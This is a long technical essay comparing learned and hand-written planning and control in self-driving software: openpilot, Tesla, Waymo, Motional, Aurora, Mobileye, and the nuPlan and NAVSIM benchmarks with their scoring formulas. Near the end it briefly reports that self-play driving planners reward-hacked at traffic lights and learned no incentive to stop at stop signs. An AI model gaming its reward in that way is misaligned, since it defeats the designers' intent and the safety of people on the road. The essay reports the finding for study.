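In Chill mode, openpilot 0.10 steers with the learned planner but still relies on what comma.ai calls a "classical lead policy" for speed. The company said its goal for version 1.0 was to replace this policy with the learned one from Experimental mode.

Version 0.11, from March 2026, had not reached that point. Its notes mention the lead-car fallback and still compare Experimental mode with openpilot's separate adaptive-cruise policy. They also report that people who run the nightly test version now prefer Experimental mode, which previously did not reliably settle on a sensible highway speed. comma.ai attributes the improvement to the new learned simulator, because the old hand-coded one could simulate only small speed changes.

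When the car from the earlier example cuts in ahead of a vehicle running openpilot in Chill mode, the network has to recognise it as the new lead car, and then a hand-written rule decides how to slow down. In Experimental mode, the learned policy plans the speed itself. In 2025 comma.ai began using the network to limit acceleration in Chill mode too, for instance when the car approaches a traffic light, based on its prediction of when a human would press the pedals. This reverses the usual arrangement in the industry, where developers add hand-written restraints to a learned driver.

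A rule for following the car ahead depends on a detector to find that car. While working on version 0.10, comma.ai found that its filtering had been discarding 78% of low-speed frames when it trained the network to report lead cars. It cut that to 52% and tested the change on 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car. The company reported that detection of stopped cars improved significantly, especially at low approach speeds. The fix changed how the company prepared training data, and the following rule could have been flawless throughout.

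In September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into five crashes in which cars running openpilot hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Three people died. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, quotes the agency's early assessment that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". That description could apply to a failure in the neural detector, the hand-written following rule or the learned speed planner. comma.ai also reported that the device in one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana, appeared to have been running third-party software. So the crashes are not yet evidence for or against either way of controlling speed.

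### Below the planner

comma.ai kept more of the code that turns a plan into commands. Two published files, in a copy from April 2024, show how the speed side worked then. The planner, in *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, loads the MPC solver that version 0.10 would later remove from Experimental mode. The controller, in *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longcontrol*, handles the delay between a command and the car's reaction to it.

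That controller is a few lines of school physics. If the plan has speed $v_0$ and acceleration $a_0$ now, and speed $v_d$ after a delay of $d$ seconds, the code aims for the acceleration

$$a = \frac{2(v_d - v_0)}{d} - a_0$$

This formula assumes that the acceleration changes steadily, so the average of $a_0$ and $a$ must produce the planned change of speed. The programmer can't know the delay exactly, so the code calculates $a$ for the shortest and longest expected delays and uses the lower result. For example, suppose the plan starts at a steady 30 metres per second and drops to 29.9 after 0.2 seconds and 29.7 after 0.4. The two results are −1.0 and −1.5 metres per second squared, so the code uses −1.5.

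openpilot's steering control combines a formula with values estimated from driving. The formula treats the car's sideways acceleration as nearly proportional to the torque on the steering wheel, after correcting for the banking of the road. comma.ai at first set the proportionality factor and a friction term from averages for each type of car. Both depend on tyre wear, tyre pressure and the state of the road, so version 0.9.0 added a program that estimates them for each car as it drives. That release extended the method from about 34% to about 60% of the cars running openpilot, and version 0.11 moved more Toyotas onto it.

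Here, developers replaced the hand-tuned numbers with learned ones but kept the hand-written equation. A formula with fitted coefficients uses both built-in knowledge and data, although the bitter lesson is usually presented as a contest between the two. The same approach would suit RSS, because its equations are fixed but somebody has to measure or choose its braking limits.

### Tesla's 300,000 lines

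In August 2023 Elon Musk livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that he said version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none of that". Musk also said that no line of code told the car to slow for speed bumps, leave room for cyclists or stop at a stop sign.

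Tesla's version 12 most likely replaced mainly hand-written planning code. Musk said the old roundabout code was in version 11's "explicit control stack", but his examples are all decisions about where to go and how fast, which is planning. Tesla already used neural networks to interpret its camera images before version 12. Musk didn't break down the 300,000 lines by component, so they may also have included code for tracking objects or predicting their movements.

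Even the planner's rules did not disappear entirely. During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but crossed the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who was in the car with Musk, said only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop, so a network that copies people will learn to roll through. Musk said that regulators had insisted on full stops and that Tesla had artificially trained the system to make them.

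Tesla removed the stop-sign instruction from the code and put the same requirement back through training. An engineer could have found the old rule, read it and tested whether it ran, but checking whether the new car obeys it requires watching the car at many stop signs.

The switch also took longer than the demonstration suggested. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, reports that Tesla switched highway driving from hand-written heuristics to an end-to-end network only at the end of September 2024. Tesla had switched city driving much earlier that year, so for some months the same car used a learned planner in the city and a hand-written one on the highway. This order is a little surprising, since highways are generally simpler. Hand-written rules may cope better where there is less variety, which would have left Tesla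 less to gain on highways, but the company may just have had other priorities.

According to Understanding AI, Elluswamy told a conference in 2025 that Tesla had used an explicit, modular approach because it was much easier to debug. Its drawback was the difficulty of writing human values as code. For example, a car could cross the centre line slightly to give a cyclist more room. A programmer who writes that decision by hand has to assign a weight to each centimetre of clearance, to an oncoming driver's discomfort and to the delay for whoever is behind, then do the same for a parked van, a horse or a puddle.

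Elluswamy's complaint is about choosing between actions. He doesn't suggest that the equations of motion were wrong, so his complaint applies more strongly to hand-written specifications than to hand-written world models. Hasuo's trouble with defining "recklessly" is a similar problem. However, RSS has an easier task than Tesla's old planner did. It only has to define the limits of acceptable driving, and the planner can decide what to do about the cyclist, the van and the puddle as long as every option is within those limits.

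### Prediction and planning merge

Motional, a robotaxi developer, has published the clearest before-and-after account of the companies with private code. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes the old stack as a conventional modular one with a rule-based planner. He is a principal engineer at the company, and his objection to the planner is that its rules conflicted and interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, which made it harder to debug as it grew. (Elluswamy had found the explicit approach easier to debug. Both could be right, if a single rule is easy to trace and several thousand interacting ones are not.)

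Motional's replacement has three steps, which we can follow through the cut-in:

1. A network called PredictNet, which Motional built for prediction, encodes the scene, including how the vehicles and the lanes relate to each other.
2. Using that encoding, the network proposes a small set of trajectories for Motional's own car, such as easing off or changing lane. A conventional optimiser adds more of them, so that the set covers most of what the car could do.
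3. A second learned model ranks all the trajectories for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving.

Motional trains prediction and planning together on a shared network, so that errors in planning can improve the predictions. It removed the old planner's rules but kept a numerical optimiser, the kind of tool comma.ai was removing that same year, to supply candidates. Hu describes joint training that does not include perception and tracking, and presents the new planner as a first step towards a fully end-to-end system.

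Some of what the rules expressed now also appears in reward functions. Motional uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score, and its engineers write explicit reward functions for safety, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. They still have to define mathematically what a violation is, but they now use the definition to train the planner, not to control its decisions on the road.

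Waymo merged more of the driving components. Its December 2025 account describes a driving model with three large parts. A sensor fusion encoder, built for speed, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then tuned on driving data, handles rare situations that need general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane, and the language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Both parts feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps and generates the car's own trajectory, all jobs that separate components did in the modular stack.

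The full model is too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to imitate it. Waymo designs the students in its vehicles with the same structure, so the description should apply to them too.

Waymo differs from both the old approach and its rivals in the format of the data passed between the parts. The parts exchange learned strings of numbers, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a form that people and ordinary programs can read. Waymo uses these structured outputs to check the driver's decisions, run its simulator efficiently and score driving. With these outputs, a separate onboard checker can still calculate the distance to the other car in the cut-in.

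Waymo had tried a simpler design in EMMA, a research model published in 2024. EMMA uses a single network based on Gemini to map camera images directly to trajectories, objects and road layout. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's researchers found it weak at spatial reasoning and expensive to run. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, said that a monolithic design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. He has a commercial interest in saying so, as Tesla has in saying the opposite. Still, Waymo built both designs, and the one it put into service has a separate part for precise perception.

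Neither Waymo nor its interviewers have given a list of what the new model replaced. Understanding AI rejects the common belief that Waymo's cars run on clunky hand-written rules, or at least finds it greatly exaggerated. That leaves open how many rules Waymo's planner once had and when the company removed them.

Wayve, a British developer, is an awkward example of replacement because it set out to avoid the old stack from the start. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls that its pitch to investors in 2017, when it was founded, discussed the classical modular approach. Wayve instead trains one network for the whole driving task. Its success or failure is evidence about learned driving, but as far as its public account shows, it had no large hand-written planner to remove.

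The single network may have more structure than its description suggests. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but could find no details of how it works. In 2024, Wayve wrote about an "Emergency Reflex" that could take in additional sensor data. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modularity of their systems because investors like the simpler story, though Waymo's marketing has its own incentives.

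### The changes by component

The table below lists the parts of the stack separately. Entries marked "code" are based on openpilot's published source files from April 2024. All other entries are based on company statements, some of them reported by journalists. The openpilot statements are release notes about public software, so readers could check them against the code, but only insiders could do that for Tesla, Waymo, Wayve or Motional.

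The control row has the most "Not disclosed" entries. These developers talk a lot about how their cars decide where to go, but very little about the code that then moves the steering and brakes.

| Component | openpilot | Tesla | Waymo | Wayve | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Neural. Lane-line output kept for display, no longer used for steering | Neural networks already in use. Any code removed in version 12 not disclosed | Learned data formats added, readable objects and road layout kept | Merged into one network | Kept outside the joint training described in February 2025 |
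| Prediction | No separate stage described for the learned policy | Not disclosed separately | Merged with planning in the world decoder | Merged into one network | Merged with planning through joint training |
| Planning | MPC in the speed planner in 2024 (code). By August 2025, replaced for steering and for Experimental-mode speed. Lead-car rule kept in Chill mode | Hand-written planner replaced in the city first, on highways from September 2024 | Learned. What it replaced not disclosed | Learned, with no earlier hand-written planner reported | Rules replaced, optimiser kept as a source of candidate trajectories |
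| Control | Hand-written speed controller in 2024 (code). Steering formula kept, with fitted coefficients | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Safety rules | Fixed limits kept in separate safety software | Stop-sign rule moved into training. Onboard checks not disclosed | Separate onboard check of each trajectory | "Safety expert sub-system", workings not disclosed | Traffic rules written into training rewards. Onboard checks not disclosed |

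## Did learned planners beat hand-written ones, and who set the rules of the test?

A company may replace a hand-written planner with a learned one because the new one drives better or because the old one has become too expensive to maintain, and it's rarely clear which from the company's announcement. Academic researchers can run both kinds of planner through the same recorded traffic and compare the results. A hand-written planner won the first large comparison of this kind, in 2023.

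### The planner that won in 2023

The comparison used nuPlan, Motional's simulator and public dataset of about 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. In nuPlan's open-loop test, the car follows the recording whatever the planner proposes, and the score measures how closely the planner's path matches the human driver's. In the closed-loop test, the planner controls the simulated car for 15 seconds, so its mistakes affect what happens next. The surrounding vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car by a simple rule.

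Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran both kinds of planner on 1,118 scenarios, a set now known as Val14. Their simplest hand-written planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following traffic that dates from 2000. It keeps to the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

$$a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

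Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the distance to the car ahead, $s^*$ the gap it should keep and $a$ its maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$ controls how acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. With $\delta = 4$, a car travelling at half its target speed with twice the required gap accelerates at about $0.69a$. If the gap shrinks to $s^*$, the bracket turns negative and the car brakes.

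Dauner and colleagues extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model). PDM-Closed assumes that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction. It then runs IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and at three positions (the lane centre and one metre to either side). That gives 15 candidate trajectories. The planner simulates each one for four seconds, scores it for obeying traffic rules, making progress and staying comfortable, and picks the best. If even the best candidate would collide within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

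On a scale of 0 to 100, PDM-Closed scored 92 in closed loop with reacting traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, scored 77 and 76. Both beat the best learned planner in the comparison, PlanCNN, which scored 72 and 73. The order reversed in open loop, where PDM-Closed scored only 42 and a small network that saw just the lane centre and the car's own recent motion scored 86. That network scored 54 and 50 in closed loop because its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

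The version that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, ahead of 24 other teams, contained a neural network that had almost no influence on the driving, because it adjusted only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead and the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds. When the researchers let a network adjust the whole trajectory, the closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58. The other leading teams started from learned trajectories and corrected them with hand-written components. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's organisers concluded that learned planners needed such corrections to drive in closed loop.

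PDM-Closed's win had limits, most of which Dauner and colleagues described. The planner never changes lane. nuPlan gave every planner a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything nearby. The traffic that reacted to the car was unrealistically passive, and the replayed traffic didn't respond to it at all. Replaying the human driver's own path scored only 80 with reactive traffic, presumably because the other cars no longer behaved as they had when the human drove. PDM-Closed's scoring function also closely resembled nuPlan's, so the planner judged its options by nearly the same criteria it was graded on.

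### How learned planners caught up

Most learned planners of that period imitated human driving. Diffusion Planner, which *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* introduced in January 2025, is a strong later example. It generates a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and it forecasts the movement of neighbouring vehicles in the same process. The paper also describes a second version that uses rules to refine the result, which raises the score on Val14 with reacting traffic from about 83 to 93.

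The table shows where hand-written rules enter each planner and lists scores on Val14 with reacting traffic. The scores come from Dauner and colleagues and from three later comparisons: *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026), *TerraZero* (2026) and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026).

| Planner | Method | Where hand-written rules act | Score |
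|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-written | Throughout | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | Throughout | 92.1 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | Nowhere | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | Nowhere | 82.8 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | Nowhere | 85.4 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | Imitation plus rules | After the network | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive, hybrid version | Imitation plus rules | During and after generation | 93.0 |
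| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | In the training reward | 90.6 |
| Gigaflow | Reinforcement learning | In the training reward | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Reinforcement learning | In the training reward | 94.2 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid FlowDrive and PDM-Closed together | Beside and after the network | 94.2 |

Planners trained only by imitation have improved by about 13 points since PlanCNN but still trail PDM-Closed by nearly seven. The planners that score higher than PDM-Closed either apply hand-written rules to the network's output or were trained on a hand-written reward.

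*CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) claimed to be the first reinforcement-learning planner to beat both imitation and rule-based planners on nuPlan. Its network proposes one trajectory for each combination of route and average speed. A "rule-augmented selector" then adjusts the network's ranking of these trajectories using measures of safety, comfort and progress. The selector runs during driving but not during training. *MDG* (2025) marks both CarPlanner and PDM-Closed as using prior knowledge of the scoring, so CarPlanner's win does not show that a network can do without rules.

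Gigaflow and TerraZero are better evidence for learned planners. Both learned by self-play, with many copies of one network driving among each other and no human demonstrations. TerraZero's network has only about 3.5 million parameters, and its output needs no rule-based correction. TerraZero beat PDM-Closed, the 2023 winner, by about two points on the 2023 test. On the term for avoiding at-fault collisions, it scored 99.0 against PDM-Closed's 97.9.

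Changing the test can change the ranking, however. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's simple reacting traffic with more realistic simulated drivers, and the rule-based planners and the hybrid planner lost points, so some of PDM-Closed's lead may have come from traffic that was easy to predict. A harder test set, Test14-hard, consists of the scenarios in which PDM-Closed did worst. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that this biases the set against PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed still scores 75.2 on it with reacting traffic, while *GRID-Planner* (2026), which reports the best results among the learned planners it compares on most of its test sets, scores 71.2. Hand-written planners have also improved. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes one that can replan its route and outperforms both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids.

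### Textbook planners behind a learned camera system

nuPlan spares a planner the errors of perception, so PDM-Closed's results might not carry over to a car that has to rely on cameras. Look tested this by taking UniAD, an end-to-end research model from 2023, and replacing only its planner. Everything else in the network stayed frozen. He built sixteen textbook planners from four ways of finding a path and four ways of turning it into a trajectory, and gave them UniAD's own detected objects, forecasts and road outlines. They drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and inserts extra cars.

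Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's learned planner, and seven scored lower. The best one raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It searches for a path the car can physically follow, then optimises the controls over the next three seconds, subject to equations of motion. The second stage is similar to the model predictive control that comma.ai removed from openpilot.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test cannot separate bad perception from bad planning. The textbook planner improved most on UniAD's planner where a car stood still or approached head-on. It did no better against cars that steered at it, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn.

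UniAD is an old model to compare against, though. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scores 44.9 on the same scenarios, above every textbook planner in the study. Look shows only that one well-known network would have driven better with a hand-written planner inside it, not that hand-written planners are better in general.

### The score that most camera-based planners now chase

Dauner was also among the researchers who built NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners that work from camera and lidar data. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes it, the planner sees a real traffic scene once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulator then moves the car along that trajectory while everyone else repeats what they did in the recording. The scorer computes

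$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

The name is short for PDM Score, because PDM-Closed uses the same formula to choose among its candidates. $NC$ stands for no at-fault collision and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area. A failure on either normally sets the score for the whole scene to zero. The other terms are progress ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). All five lie between 0 and 1.

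People chose how to define every term in the formula. They decided that hitting a static object halves the collision term, and that a collision doesn't count against a car that is standing still. $TTC$ drops to zero if the car would hit something within a set time at its current speed and heading. $C$ depends on fixed thresholds for acceleration and jerk. The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan challenge. Progress is a fraction of the distance that PDM-Closed would cover in the same scene. Human drivers average 0.875 on that measure, which limits their overall score to 94.8 even though they have no collisions and never leave the road.

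NAVSIM's formula is therefore a small hand-written specification with its own rough theory of blame, but it is much weaker than RSS. Suppose two cars travel at 25 metres per second, ten metres apart, and the car in front holds its speed for the four seconds of the recording. The car behind hits nothing and isn't closing the gap, so it can earn full marks for both collisions and time to collision, which NAVSIM calculates by assuming the car continues as it is. RSS, with the parameters used earlier, requires a gap of 58.2 metres, because the car in front might brake as hard as possible.

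The current version, NAVSIM v2, has more rules. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives its formula, the Extended PDM Score, as

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,C + 2\,EC}{16}$$

$DDC$ penalises driving against the traffic, and $TLC$ penalises running a red light, which the original score ignored. $LK$ checks lane keeping, but according to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the scorer switches this check off at junctions, where the map's lane centre may be unreliable. $EC$, for extended comfort, penalises a planner whose successive plans differ in acceleration and jerk. The score still has no term for stop signs.

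The new version also excuses a planner for any failure that the human driver committed in the same scene, by setting the affected term to 1 (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). This presumably prevents unfair penalties where the map is wrong or the driver had good reason to cross a line, but if the human ran a red light, the planner may also run it without penalty. Regulators, by contrast, did not excuse Tesla's rolling stops. The filter changes results enough that *DriveFuture* (2026) uses different names for scores from before and after the official leaderboard adopted it.

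For its hardest scenes, NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage of artificial follow-up scenes, in which the car has moved or turned from its recorded position. The scorer gives most weight to the scenes nearest to where the planner's first trajectory ended, then multiplies the scores from the two stages. This tests recovery from a mistake, but the planner still doesn't drive continuously among people who respond to it.

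### Ten collisions in a thousand scenes

Suppose planner A makes 0.90 of the possible progress and planner B makes 0.85. Planner A causes a collision in 10 of 1,000 scenes, and planner B causes none. Every other term is 1 for both.

In a scene without a collision, planner A scores $(5\times0.90+5+2)/12 = 0.958$. In the ten scenes with a collision it scores zero, so its average is

$$\frac{990\times0.958 + 10\times0}{1000} = 0.949$$

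Planner B scores $(5\times0.85+5+2)/12 = 0.938$ in every scene, so planner A has the higher average. Planner A would stay ahead with up to 21 collisions. Under the v2 formula, planner A averages 0.959 and planner B 0.953, and planner A stays ahead with up to 16 collisions. A thousand four-second scenes add up to 67 minutes of driving, but NAVSIM selects difficult scenes, so the collision rate on ordinary roads would be lower.

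Within one scene, the rule "don't cause a collision" looks absolute because the scores are multiplied, so a collision makes the result zero no matter how much progress the planner makes. But averaging over scenes means the rule isn't enforced, because a planner can offset each collision by going a little faster everywhere else.

Because the order of these steps matters, *S2Planner* (2026) warns against rebuilding a planner's score from its average on each term. For TransFuser, one of NAVSIM's baseline planners, putting the published averages into the formula gives 80.1, but the true score is 84.0. The true score is higher because failures tend to fall in the same scenes, and further failures can't lower the score of a scene that already has zero.

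Something close to the example has happened on nuPlan, whose score has the same structure. Mosaic runs a learned planner and PDM-Closed side by side, rejects trajectories that it predicts will end in an at-fault collision, and picks the better of those that remain. When Le Large and colleagues removed the rejection step, Mosaic caused 40 at-fault collisions in Val14's 1,118 scenarios and scored 92.82. That was higher than the 92.37 scored by PDM-Closed alone with the rejection step, which caused only 17. With both planners and the rejection step, Mosaic had 16 collisions and scored 94.18. The researchers judged ten of those 16 to be unavoidable faults of the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin with the car already in a crash.

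Many of the top entries in the NAVSIM table are now learned planners. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports up to 94.6 on the original score for a planner that uses only cameras. PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner, gets 89.1, even though it has perfect knowledge of the scene and the score uses its own formula. It loses points mainly on collisions and time to collision, which may be because it assumes everyone will keep their present speed, whereas the recorded drivers braked and turned.

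*PlanWAM* (2026) reports a v2 score of 90.9, which is 0.6 points higher than the human drivers' score. Its collision term averages 99.0 out of 100. Hitting a static object loses only half the points for a scene, so that average corresponds to roughly 10 to 20 at-fault collisions per 1,000 scenes. The human drivers had none on the original test. PlanWAM's higher ranking therefore doesn't show that it is the safer driver.

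### Learning from the marking scheme

Hydra-MDP, which won the first NAVSIM challenge, learned from a rule-based scorer's grades as well as from human driving. During training, the scorer uses the true positions and movements of every vehicle to grade many candidate trajectories for each scene, and the network learns to predict those grades from sensor data alone. When driving, it predicts a grade on each term for each candidate, combines the grades with an estimate of how human the trajectory looks, and picks the best candidate. On NAVSIM's public leaderboard, Hydra-MDP scores 91.3 and TransFuser, the planner it extends, scores 83.9.

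The network now uses a learned estimate of what the collision rule would decide. If it fails to detect a cyclist, it may give a perfect safety score to a trajectory that hits her, even though an engineer could read the original rule and find nothing wrong with it.

Other developers use the specification as a reward. *FlowR2A* (2026) builds its training reward from the same PDM score that it uses for evaluation. CarPlanner's reward combines closeness to the human trajectory with terms for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. TerraZero's reward includes a bonus for reaching a goal and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, discomfort, poor lane position and driving in reverse, among others. TerraZero varies the weights of these terms during training and gives them to the network as input, so its developers can later make the same network more or less cautious by changing the weights.

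A reward has the same weakness as an average score. Suppose a faster way of driving earns 0.05 more for progress and raises the probability of a collision by 0.001. If the penalty for a collision is $p$, the faster way has the higher expected reward whenever

$$0.05 > 0.001\,p$$

that is, for any penalty below 50. With a penalty of 10, training pushes the planner towards the extra collisions. A penalty of 100 reverses this case, but for any finite penalty there is some gain in progress that outweighs a small enough risk. Raising it further may also produce a car that refuses to pull out of a junction.

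The designer can also write the reward badly. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners by self-play on a detailed map of a real city. They found reward hacking at traffic lights, where the planners collected reward without doing what the designers intended. The reward also gave the planners no incentive to stop at stop signs. TerraZero's simulator, by contrast, counts a stop only if the car stays below a set speed for a minimum time before crossing the line. Somebody had to write that definition, and getting it right became more important when planners learned to drive without human examples.

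### One specification for every planner

These comparisons only partly support the claim that hand-engineered driving software lost to learning. Planners trained by reinforcement learning have beaten PDM-Closed on nuPlan, and camera-based planners have beaten it on NAVSIM. Planners trained only by imitation have not beaten it on nuPlan with reacting traffic, and adding rules to an imitation planner still brings a large gain. Anyone choosing a planner today has good reason to start with a learned one and some reason to keep hand-written code around it.

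The benchmarks can't rank specifications in the same way, because each applies one specification to all its entrants. If a planner learns from the PDM score and then wins by that score, this is evidence that it can satisfy people's definition of good driving, but not that the definition is good or that a learned one would be better. Waymo's Critic, which grades its cars' driving, is a deployed example of learned scoring. To compare a learned scorer with a hand-written one, researchers would need a standard independent of both, such as which of two planners has fewer crashes on real roads.

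The results also don't directly test the motion limits in RSS. PDM-Closed assumes that everyone keeps their speed, a forecast that a network can improve on by anticipating braking. But the RSS limit $b_{\max}$ is a bound, so a recorded driver's gentle braking doesn't make it wrong. Neither nuPlan's nor NAVSIM's score includes the RSS distance, so a planner could rank first on both while following too closely for RSS in every scene. Preventing that would require a check that can reject a trajectory while the car is driving.

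## Which explicit rules still bind a learned driver?

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a blog post from August 2026, describes such a check in its cars, a separate onboard system that tests every trajectory the driving model proposes against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo executive who warned against relying on single end-to-end systems, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end driving and found that it did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which the company operates.

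### Checks on the planned trajectory

Waymo also calls the checking system "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, which seems slightly inconsistent with "hard constraints". Some checks hardly need learning, since a program can tell whether a plan exceeds a speed limit or demands more grip than the tyres have just by comparing numbers. The risk of a collision depends on where other road users will be in a few seconds, and a network may estimate that better than a formula does. So people may have written the constraints while a network judges some of the cases, but Waymo hasn't published how the work is divided. If a network decides whether a plan breaks the law, the backstop is a second learned system with a veto, and any proof about the car's behaviour would have to cover that network too.

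The chip company NVIDIA supplies driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. It describes an end-to-end stack that does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the second stack "safety-certified" and says it handles perception as well as planning. That perception could help if the end-to-end network fails to notice the car cutting in. But NVIDIA doesn't explain what happens when the two stacks disagree, for instance whether the classical one can replace a trajectory or only brake in an emergency. The CLA's software is also a Level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it at all times.

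Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, gives examples of its rules. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the company's software proposes a broad set of trajectories many times a second, ranks them and follows the best. It proposes only trajectories that a truck can physically drive. Most of the ranking comes from recordings of expert drivers, through a method that treats a trajectory's reward $R$ and its probability as two versions of the same thing:

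$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

Training adjusts $R$ until the trajectories that experts chose become the most probable ones. This works well where the experts drive as the developer wants, but it fails at stop signs. Suppose that 0.5% of drivers stop fully, which is Ashok Elluswamy's figure for Tesla's data, and that the rest roll through. A reward that reproduces their behaviour must then score rolling higher than stopping by $\ln(0.995/0.005)$, or about 5.3. Engineers could add a bonus of 6 for stopping, but they would be guessing that 6 is enough at every junction. They could instead write a rule that removes rolling from the list.

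Aurora calls such rules invariants. The truck must stop at red lights, must not leave the roadway, and must not avoid one collision by causing another. The fifth rule of RSS also includes this last condition. Bagnell says many invariants cover situations that even experts have rarely met, such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway. He doesn't say whether the ranker discards a trajectory that breaks an invariant or just gives it a very bad score.

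In computer science, an invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every later step preserves. Bagnell says Aurora often uses the word in this sense. The RSS safety proof has the same form, with a safe gap as the property. To prove "never leaves the roadway" this way, Aurora would have to show that at every step at least one available trajectory stays on the road and leaves another such trajectory for the next step. If the truck enters a bend too fast, every available trajectory may leave the road. Aurora's articles explain the idea but contain no such proof.

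In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Aurora co-founder Urmson (2024) accepts the bitter lesson, writing that his field has learned that data-centric systems will outperform hand-engineered ones as computation grows. He still keeps invariants, and writes that the need to verify and constrain these systems has never been greater. The Texas traffic code, he notes, is clear about red lights but doesn't specify how quickly a driver should slow down after being cut off. Aurora writes the red-light rule explicitly and uses learning to decide how to respond to the cut-in. RSS is an attempt to quantify part of what the traffic code leaves open.

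Urmson, who has a rival product to promote, also expects that systems sold as end-to-end won't stay that way, because their developers will have to patch code onto the output to enforce rules such as stopping at stop signs. Tesla had already met this problem by 2023 and, according to Elon Musk, dealt with it in training instead of adding code.

In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, describes "analytical" guardrails that act directly on trajectories and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins. They can use the readable tracks and maps that GM's network produces. Agarwal thinks guardrails around an ordinary end-to-end model aren't enough, because engineers still can't inspect or validate its inner workings. His design also allows training rewards that penalise collisions and leaving the road, so the same requirement can shape the planner during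 training and later limit its plans. The post doesn't specify whether a guardrail rejects a bad trajectory or adjusts it.

Mobileye, which invented RSS, appears to combine a planner that is at least partly learned with explicit safety rules. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) assigns dedicated AI models to sensing, planning and acting, and describes RSS as a set of core safety principles "that don't need to be learned". Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists a "learned driving policy" beside "mathematical safety models". In September 2026, Mobileye still called RSS foundational to its safety architecture for vehicles. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a slower reasoning layer that can make the planner more cautious but doesn't issue steering or braking commands. None of these accounts gives the share of planning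 that is learned. They show that a company can combine learned planning with explicit rules, but they offer little evidence of how well the combination works, partly because Mobileye has a commercial reason to promote RSS.

### Limits that rely on an attentive human

openpilot's safety rules don't mention traffic at all. They run on the panda, a small device that connects openpilot's computer to the car's internal network. In comma.ai's account, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda stores a variable that determines whether control messages may reach the car. Switching on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or touching the brake clears it. The panda also restricts the messages themselves, so that a faulty command can't jerk the wheel.

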